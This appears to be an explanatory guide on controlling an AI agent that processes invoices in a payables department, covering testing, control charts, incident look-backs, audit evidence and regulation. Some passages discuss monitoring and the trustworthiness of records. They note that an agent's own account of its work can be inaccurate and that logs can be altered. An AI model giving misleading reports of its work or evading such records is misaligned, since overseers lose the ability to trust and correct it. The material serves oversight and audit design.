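COSO advises companies to treat instructions, data connections and rules as controlled settings, with a version history, approvals and a plan for reversing changes. The configuration record stored with each invoice should include the model name given in the vendor's response. KPMG suggests asking whether a coordinating agent can choose the model for each task. If it can, two invoices processed on the same afternoon may have different configurations. Somebody also has to read the vendor's notices, because the responses may not show that the model has changed. On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Facchini, it disclosed this in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

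The department should lock the model version where the vendor allows it, mainly to gain time to test a replacement. Facchini read the terms of five model developers and one hosting company and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. The companies' stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. Facchini could compare stated and actual notice in two cases, and in both the vendor had stated six months but gave three.

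Before changing an agent's configuration, the department runs the old and new versions on a retained set of past invoices. An experienced person has verified the answers, and nobody uses the set to tune the agent's instructions. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) recommend setting a measurable requirement for each kind of risk in advance and holding back any update that fails one, whatever its average score. They tried this by hand on seven Claude models with 25 prompts. Database and login functions stayed stable between versions, while tasks that required a strict data format varied more. The trial is too small to give useful rates, but it supports setting separate limits for double payments, wrong accounts and wrongly held invoices.

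Some differences between two test runs are due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of models from 2023 in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. At those rates, 1,000 invoices would produce 28 to 70 differences even without an update. The department should therefore first run the old configuration twice and compare the results.

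A comparison of the old and new versions of an agent should cover individual invoices as well as totals. Suppose the old version gets 972 of 1,000 invoices right and the new one gets 977. The gain of five could consist of 20 corrected invoices and 15 newly wrong ones. If eight of the 15 come from one supplier, the update has probably introduced a new shared cause of error.

A version that passes can start with 5% of the work, or 25 invoices a day, while the old version handles the rest. Software should pick the 25 at random, because results from familiar suppliers are weak evidence of how the new version will handle others. At five minutes each, a clerk can check all of them in about two hours. The trial should include a month-end, since some faults appear only under certain conditions. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over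 an hour, and code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product all missed it. Anthropic now plans longer tr
ial periods and gradual releases for any change that might reduce quality.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* recommends naming in advance the events that automatically increase review, such as a change in the model or data, or a jump in how often staff override the AI. This is one practitioner's opinion, but setting these rules in advance means nobody has to argue for extra checks when the department is busy.

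The last requirement is the ability to return to an earlier version. In one of COSO's cases, a vendor's update to text-recognition software made a legal team's contract tool less accurate, and the team restored the earlier version within 24 hours. Rollbacks need to be rehearsed because they can spread a fault, as happened when Knight Capital tried to restore old code and spread its fault to seven more servers. A rollback also leaves any wrong entries in the ledger, and it is no longer possible once the vendor retires the old version. The department may then have to give the work back to its clerks.

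### COSO's reconciliation agent

Even a change to one number can need approval. COSO gives the example of an agent that reconciles accounts and posts a match automatically only when its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to decide. Changing the threshold requires approval from more than one person and a log of the evidence. Staff then sample the results and watch for changes in the model's behaviour.

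The sample should concentrate on the items that the change affects. Suppose the agent posts 8,000 matches a month at a threshold of 95%, and 16 of them are wrong. Lowering the threshold to 90% adds 1,000 matches, of which 30 are wrong. The overall error rate rises only from 0.2% to 0.5%, but the number of errors almost triples. A random sample of 100 from all postings would include about 11 of the new matches, probably with no errors among them. A sample of 100 from the new matches alone would include about three errors.

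COSO also lists "threshold creep" as a risk. Several small reductions in a confidence threshold can lead to far more automatic posting than anyone would have approved in one step. A threshold can also become too low without anyone changing it, because a new model may assign 95% confidence to weaker matches than the old one did.

### Watching for changes with a control chart

A control chart plots a measurement over time against a limit that ordinary variation rarely exceeds. Suppose a larger company checks n = 200 random invoices a day, and its agent normally gets p = 1% of them wrong, or two a day. The usual limit is three standard deviations, or three sigma, above the average:

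upper limit = p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.01 + 3√(0.01 × 0.99/200) ≈ 0.031

Since 3.1% of 200 is 6.2, seven or more errors in a day raise an alarm. If errors are independent, chance alone produces that many about once every 230 working days, or roughly a year. If the true error rate triples to 3%, each day has a 39% chance of raising the alarm, so the fault would typically last two or three days before anyone noticed.

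This limit assumes that the true error rate is the same every day. Clustered errors violate that assumption even when the sample is random. Suppose the company processes 2,000 invoices a day, and half of its errors come from one supplier that sends a month's invoices on a single day. On that day about 21 of the 200 checked invoices are wrong, so the chart raises an alarm every month about a known problem. On other days the usual count is one, and errors have to reach seven times their normal level before the chart raises an alarm.

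The company could widen the limit by multiplying the variance, p(1 − p)/n, by the design effect. With a design effect of 4, the limit rises to 5.2%, and it takes 11 errors to raise an alarm. This reduces false alarms but misses more real faults. Separate charts for each document type or cause are usually more useful, and COSO also suggests tracking accuracy by document type.

For example, suppose credit notes make up 2% of the documents and a fault makes the agent get all of them wrong. The overall error rate rises to about 3%, which the main chart would probably miss on the first day. But the daily sample includes about four credit notes. At a 1% error rate, two of the four would be wrong by chance only about once in 1,700 days, so two wrong credit notes are enough for an alarm. The first day's sample has about a 91% chance of including at least two credit notes. However, 20 charts with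 one false alarm a year each would produce more than one a month, so the company should chart only the main document types.

The payables department checks only 24 random invoices a day. With a baseline error rate of 1%, two errors in a day would exceed the daily limit, and chance alone would cause that about once every two months. Plotting errors weekly, across all 120 sampled invoices, gives fewer false alarms but a slower warning.

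Some useful measurements, such as the share of invoices that the agent holds or the spread of its confidence scores, need no checking by staff and cover all 500 invoices a day. In one of COSO's examples, a wrong currency setting made an agent flag matches as exceptions and delayed the month-end close by two days. A chart of held items would have shown this problem, but a chart of wrong entries might not have.

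A control chart can't reveal an error that the agent has made since its first day, and neither can a comparison with last year's figures. The error line also falls if reviewers stop noticing errors, so the department should plot next to it the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch.

### When an agent makes an error

When a clerk types a wrong digit, a colleague corrects the entry and adds it to the month's error count. An agent's wrong entry may be one of hundreds with the same cause, so somebody has to check what else that cause affected before treating the error as isolated. Clerks' errors sometimes need the same check, for instance after a supervisor has circulated a wrong rule.

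On the illustrative figures, reviewers find 63 errors a month, and fully investigating each one would take too long. A clerk could instead test each error for ten minutes by rerunning the invoice several times and trying a few similar ones, which would take about ten hours a month. If the error varies between runs and doesn't appear in the similar invoices, the clerk can correct it and add it to the error count, but any other error needs a fuller response.

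### A credit note entered as a bill

Suppose a clerk checking random invoices finds that the agent has entered a $500 credit note as a $500 bill. The figures in this example are illustrative.

Before changing anything, she saves the original file, the text that the document reader passed to the agent, the agent's entry and the configuration record. The saved text shows that the agent received 500.00, although the supplier prints credits in brackets, as (500.00), which may explain the error. She also puts a temporary hold on all unpaid credit notes, because money could leave the company while she investigates.

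Next she reproduces the error in the test copy of the accounting system, where the agent makes it in all five runs. She then tests 20 other credit notes, ten with brackets and ten with minus signs, using both the current document reader and the previous version. The current reader drops every pair of brackets but keeps every minus sign. The previous version reads all 20 correctly. According to the configuration record, the reader's vendor updated it nine working days ago. The fault is in the reader, so rewriting the agent's instructions would be a mistake.

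The department can now limit the stop to documents with bracketed amounts. It sends these, about six a day, to the clerks and lets the agent continue with the rest.

The look-back covers the period since the update and the month before it, in case the recorded date is wrong or the fault is older. Because the look-back must not depend on the faulty reader, a fixed rule searches the original files for bracketed amounts, and clerks check the scanned documents that the rule can't search. Together they find 36 credit notes entered as bills since the update and none from the month before.

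They also find 14 bills on which the reader had misread a bracketed discount as an extra charge. The matching rule had stopped all 14 because their totals exceeded those on the orders, and clerks had corrected them one at a time without recording the cause. Recording it each time could have revealed the fault days earlier.

Each of the 36 credit notes overstates the company's debts by $1,000, or $36,000 in total. The company has already paid 12 of them, so it asks those suppliers to return $6,000 and to honour another $6,000 in unused credit. Someone who did not prepare the correcting entries approves them, since a bulk correction can spread a new mistake as fast as the agent spread the old one. COSO recommends logging the problem, its root cause, the correction and the results of later tests.

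The clerk adds the credit note to the retained test set, along with variants such as a bracketed discount and an amount marked "CR", because a future reader could read this one file correctly and still misread similar ones. The department also adds a fixed rule that rejects any document headed "credit note" if its amount is positive.

The agent's named owner decides when the agent may handle bracketed amounts again. The conditions for restarting should be written down before anyone is under pressure to restart. In this case, the department returns to the previous reader, runs the whole test set and finishes the look-back. It then gives bracketed documents back to the agent in small batches. If the vendor had withdrawn the previous reader, the clerks would have to keep handling those documents until a replacement passed the same tests.

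### Errors that don't recur and fixes that cause new ones

Many errors are harder to reproduce than this one. Anthropic found that one of its 2025 faults depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before it, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next. In 2026, two unrelated experiments helped hide the Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm its cause.

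A department that reruns an invoice 20 times without an error hasn't shown that the problem is gone, because a fault that appears in up to about 14% of runs could still be missed. But it can run a look-back without reproducing the error. Clerks can use the saved records to find and check other invoices that had the same layout, arrived in the same hour or went through the same configuration. If they find no cause, they should record "cause unknown" in the log, and the department should sample similar invoices more heavily for a while.

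Correcting an agent also risks causing errors in other work, which retraining a clerk is less likely to do. A clerk who has just learned the right tax treatment for delivery charges may forget or misunderstand it, but she is unlikely to start mishandling roof repairs, and her colleagues' work doesn't change. A new instruction to an agent takes effect on every invoice at once. An agent told to "use the standard rate for delivery charges" might apply that rate to an exempt item because the invoice mentions delivery. Anthropic's instruction to keep an agent's answers short also made its code worse.

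Removing an old fix can be just as risky. In August 2025, Anthropic corrected what it believed was the root cause of a fault and removed a workaround from December 2024. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, which then began to affect users. A corrected instruction should therefore go through the same tests and gradual release as any other change, while clerks process the affected invoices by hand.

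## Showing auditors and regulators that the controls work

A department's own tests and samples may satisfy its managers. If the company is listed on a US stock exchange, its top officers also have to publicly vouch for its controls, and an outside auditor may have to examine them.

### Who answers for the agent's work

Sections 302 and 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) make people responsible for internal control over financial reporting, with no exception for work done by software. Under Section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that, to their knowledge, it contains no material misstatement, that they are responsible for the controls behind it and have evaluated them, and that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. Under Section 404, management publishes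 a yearly assessment of these controls, and at larger companies the external auditor gives its own opinion on them.

Two officers can't examine every process, so many companies have lower-level managers sign for their own areas. EY's *Corporate governance in focus* (2026) describes these sub-certifications as central to how companies now comply with SOX. In the payables department, the agent's named owner would sign a statement each quarter that the controls had operated, listing any that had failed. The signature provides assurance only if the owner understands the agent well enough to refuse to sign.

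Under the PCAOB's standard, the severity of a control weakness depends on the misstatement it could allow, even if none has occurred. The errors in the payables example cost a few thousand dollars a month, too little to matter in a listed company's accounts, but one agent that codes every invoice could cause a much larger misstatement than any single clerk. Auditors may therefore take more interest in the agent than its record so far would suggest.

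KPMG (2026) reports that external auditors now ask companies whether they use AI in financial reporting. It also finds that most finance departments can manage the AI tools they know about but can't reliably account for all the tools in use, including workflows that employees build themselves. A company therefore needs a complete list of its agents before anyone can sign off on them.

### Whether anyone can vouch for an agent's decisions

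Alex Li argues that agents weaken the basis for these certifications. Li says SOX is based on the assumptions that people design, operate and monitor controls, that a company can identify who operated each one, and that auditors can reconstruct the evidence afterwards. Li identifies six gaps that arise when agents take part in financial reporting. The central one is "epistemic opacity", where important reporting depends on decisions whose logic is hidden, varies between runs or leaves too little trace to reconstruct. Li claimed in an earlier version of the paper that a certifier can't meaningfully evaluate such a process, but claims in the later version only that the chief executive's assurance may be weaker.

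Compliance Week's *SOX was built for humans. AI doesn't fit that model* points out that companies' procedures for disputed decisions assume there is a person to identify, question and hold accountable. Sampath (2026), in *When AI Writes the Number*, warns that if a company leaves AI governance to its IT department, the certifying officer may find nobody who can account for a figure.

Certifying officers rely on approvals, reconciliations and samples, and have never questioned most of the clerks whose work they vouch for. Auditors don't put much weight on a clerk's explanation either, because under the PCAOB's standard, inquiry alone is not enough to show that a control is effective. A clerk asked in February about an invoice from the previous June may not remember it, or may invent a sensible reason.

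Suppose the agent records a $60,000 roof repair as a new asset when the company's policy is to treat repairs as an expense. An auditor can work out the right treatment from the invoice, the contract and the policy, and see that the entry is wrong. This check, called re-performance, doesn't require access to the agent's reasoning. It also works if the agent would give a different answer tomorrow or if the vendor has retired the model. The agent's owner can explain which instruction applied and how the department tested it. When the work has a right answer, a certifier who has a knowledgeable owner, complete records and re-performance to rely on can therefore have about as good a basis for certifying the controls as a department of clerks would provide.

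Estimates are harder to verify. Suppose a supplier is suing the company, and competent accountants could defend any estimate of the likely cost from $100,000 to $400,000. If an agent proposes $150,000 and a second accountant re-performs the work and arrives at $300,000, the difference doesn't show that the agent was wrong. The auditor needs to know which facts and assumptions led to the figure and why the company rejected the alternatives. If a manager simply accepts the agent's number, nobody can supply that reasoning, and Li's objection holds. COSO advises companies to keep AI assistance separate from the authoritative decision in areas of significant impact, and to document the assumptions, limitations and contrary information behind a judgment. A person therefore has to choose the assumptions and be ready to defend them.

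Auditors also question people to detect fraud, because someone hiding something may contradict a colleague or the documents. Questioning an agent is a poor substitute, but anyone who wants to misuse the agent has to change its instructions, data or permissions, so the auditor can question the people with access to those. Li's argument is also right about any agent with poor records, because an auditor cannot re-perform the agent's work if nobody kept the documents it worked from.

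### Relying on the agent or redoing its work

How much evidence a company needs depends on how it uses the agent's output. Under COSO's working definition, reliance occurs when management depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works in practice. COSO illustrates reliance with two ways of checking journal entries, the individual records in a company's accounts.

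If AI matches journal entries to their supporting documents and management approves the posting using only the AI's output, management is relying on the AI. The company then has to document the instructions, configuration and model version, explain how it chose any samples, show how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support both the design and the operation of the control.

In the second case, AI suggests the matches, and the person responsible for the control redoes the matching for all the entries or a sample, then documents the review and approval. COSO doesn't count this as reliance, so the company may need proportionately less evidence about the AI, but it still needs a record of the person's work.

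The payables controls divide less neatly.

| Evidence that the control works (illustrative) | Does management rely on AI? |
|---|---|
| A manager approves postings from the agent's list of matches | Yes |
| A second vendor's model chooses the same account as the agent | Yes, on both models |
| A fixed rule compares the order with an amount the agent read from the invoice | Partly, because the rule depends on the agent's reading |
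| A clerk codes an invoice from the original documents before seeing the agent's answer | No, for that invoice |

COSO's second example still has a problem if the person redoes only a sample of the work. Even if a sample of 100 invoices contains no errors, the overall error rate could be almost 3%, and the company depends on the agent for the other 9,900. It makes sense to keep the fuller records for every invoice, since software can save them automatically and nobody can find out later which model version was used if it wasn't recorded.

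Vendors hold some of the evidence. For outsourced work, companies often use a SOC 1 report as evidence, which is an outside auditor's report on a service provider's controls. KPMG warns that companies need to check whether these reports adequately cover agent-specific risks. The SEC's accounting staff share this concern, and Thomson Reuters' *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders Not Prescriptive Rules for Financial Reporting* quotes an official asking what assurance companies get about the AI in their providers' services.

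### What a useful record holds

An SEC accounting official called the ability to retrace an AI system's steps a key safeguard, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). Retracing the steps for the office chair invoice would require six kinds of information.

| Part of the record | What it holds for the chairs (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The model version, instructions, tools and settings in force that day |
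| Inputs | Both versions of the invoice, the order, the delivery record and the text that reached the agent |
| Actions | Each use of a tool, with its time and result, and the entry in the ledger |
| Approvals | Who approved $4,560, for which bank account and under which spending limit, and any earlier refusal |
| Exceptions | The hold on the $4,800 invoice, the reason for it and who cleared it |
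| Population | The number of invoices received that month, and which ones the record leaves out and why |

These details are usually stored in several systems. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) say the main weakness is in the handoffs between systems, because a series of individually authorised actions can add up to something no single system's controls would catch. The email system, the agent, the ledger and the bank should therefore all use the same reference number for an invoice. Once a quarter, someone outside payables could pick a payment and try to trace it back to the supplier's original email.

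The date of the evidence also matters. *Soei* (2026), a study of agents that write software, examines whether the evidence that a change works is newer than the change. A payables agent could have perfect test results that all predate its current instructions.

An agent's own explanation, such as the "confession" of PocketOS's coding agent, doesn't belong among the main evidence. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, calls such self-reports useful but insufficient, because the agent being examined may also be the one reporting. A log that the agent can't edit is better evidence of what it did, though it may not show why.

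Brömme also notes that a digital signature shows that someone used a particular key, but not that they had authority to approve the payment, and that a recorded approval shows that a person approved it, but not that they understood it. Keeping more records can also create a problem, since invoices can contain personal data that the company may later have to delete.

### How far to trust a record

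Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could alter it without anyone noticing.

| Level | Kind of record | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account of its work | The agent, or anyone else who handles the account |
| 1 | A log that the agent can't change | The vendor, or the staff who run the system |
| 2 | Signed records whose fingerprints an outside party holds | A vendor that invents an entry before anyone signs it |
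| 3 | Records from secured hardware that proves which program produced them | Someone who has broken the hardware's own security |

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a record, and changing even one character of the record changes the code. To reach level 2, the department's software could sign each record and send a combined fingerprint of the day's log to the external auditor every night. If an administrator edited a January entry in March to hide a mistake, the log would no longer match the code the auditor had received. This costs little to run. Level 3 is probably out of reach for a company that uses a hosted model, unless the vendor offers it.

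The overall level is that of the weakest record the auditor's conclusion depends on, so one unsupported statement from the agent can reduce a well-kept file to level 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scale to a hypothetical purchasing agent that matches invoices to orders. If an operator deleted entries from the list of exceptions, an external firm with a level 2 log could detect it, but neither the agent's monthly statement nor an internal audit based on the vendor's logs could reveal it.

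Better records don't correct a blind spot that the auditor shares with the agent. In the common-cause model, an external firm that uses the agent's model family and a level 2 log reports 90% of cases where someone altered the log, but only 8.9% of the duplicate invoices that the agent missed. These percentages are based on assumed values, not real audits.

A record can also be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the result was exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its tool could read. A fingerprint of such a page would pass every test for tampering but cover only the first part of the page. Similarly, a log entry could prove that a document reader passed ten pages of an invoice to the payables agent without showing that the invoice had eleven.

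They therefore want every important record to show whether the reading finished, what population it came from, and what it excludes and why. If a record lacks any of these details, an auditor may draw conclusions only about the part that somebody observed.

Brömme offers a simple measure of what is missing:

coverage = expected events with a record / all expected events

If the mail server received 10,000 invoices in a month and the agent's log covers 9,940 of them, coverage is 99.4%, and somebody has to find out what happened to the other 60. The count of invoices received has to come from outside the agent's log, because otherwise an invoice missing from the log would be missing from both numbers and coverage would always be 100%. Even full coverage doesn't prove that every invoice was logged, since a paper invoice in somebody's drawer never reached the mail server.

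### What regulators require

As of October 2026, US regulators mostly apply existing rules to agents. Thomson Reuters reports that the SEC's staff plan to issue reminders about AI in financial reporting rather than prescriptive rules. The PCAOB sets auditing standards for the auditors of US public companies, but none is specific to AI. CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1* says the board's amendments on technology-assisted analysis don't specifically cover AI either. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities* reports that the board is asking whether it should update its standards because of AI. In the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), a board member giving a personal view said the organisation was lagging.

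The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has published guidance for audit firms that use generative and agentic AI in their audits. FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first from any audit regulator. FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) groups the safeguards into system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review, and leaves the amount of each to professional judgement. The guidance is written for auditors and their own tools, but a UK company can borrow these ideas for its payables agent.

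FINRA, the private body that regulates US securities brokers, confirms in *GenAI* that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system suited to its business. On agents, FINRA offers only points that firms "may wish to consider", such as where to put human oversight, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them. It also suggests keeping logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used.

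US bank regulators' main guidance on models does not cover AI agents. Three agencies issued it on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance on model risk from 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it covers neither a bank's payables agent nor its invoice-matching rule.

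Banks still have to control both. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, but KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) notes that supervisors can criticise weak risk management when it is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, points out that the guidance leaves banks to set suitable controls for excluded tools through their own governance. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI agents.

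The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its human-oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that only codes supplier invoices would not normally be high-risk. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) explains that Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with stronger oversight for more autonomous systems. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

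| Rule or guidance | Who it applies to | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| SOX Sections 302 and 404 | US-listed companies and their top officers, and the auditors of larger ones | Yes |
| PCAOB auditing standards | Auditors of US public companies | Yes |
| COSO's generative AI publication | Organisations that choose to use it | No |
| FRC guidance on AI | UK audit firms | No |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | US securities brokers | Yes |
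| FINRA's suggestions on agents | US securities brokers | No |
| US guidance on model risk | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets; excludes agents | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Yes, from the postponed dates |

### A control record for the payables agent

The department can list its main controls in a one-page record for the auditor. In this illustrative record, the agent may receive, match and code invoices, but may not approve them, release payments or change bank details. The head of finance operations is the agent's named owner and signs the record each quarter. Nobody who edits the agent's instructions may run the tests.

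| Risk | Control | Owner | Test | Evidence | Stopping condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays a reissued invoice twice | A fixed rule holds any repeat of supplier and amount within 60 days | Payables manager | Run 20 known duplicates through the test system each quarter | Rule version, held invoices and reasons for release | Two double payments with one cause: freeze similar unpaid invoices |
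| The agent misreads a rule and chooses wrong accounts | A second vendor's model chooses separately, in batches of 200 | Financial controller | Clerks code 24 random invoices a day from the originals | Both models' choices, the clerk's choice and her reasons | More than 12 disagreements in a batch: hold the next batch |
| Money goes to a false bank account | Only staff can save new details, after telephoning the supplier | Treasury manager | Try each month to save a change from the agent's account | Permissions, refused attempts and call notes | Any such change succeeds: disable the agent and freeze payments |
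| Someone changes the agent without approval | Two people approve each change after tests on past invoices | Finance systems manager | Compare each invoice's configuration with the approved list every week | Configuration records, test results and approvals | Any unapproved configuration: stop the agent and start a look-back |
| Invoices or records go missing | Staff compare the mail server's count with the log and ledger each day | Financial accountant | Trace 60 random emails to the ledger each month | Counts, exclusions with reasons, and fingerprints held by the auditor | A gap unexplained after one working day: start no new batches |
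| Reviewers overlook errors | Each reviewer checks at most 48 invoices a day | Payables manager | Seed 100 errors a month | The hidden list of errors and the results | Catch rate below 50%: cut batches to 50 invoices |
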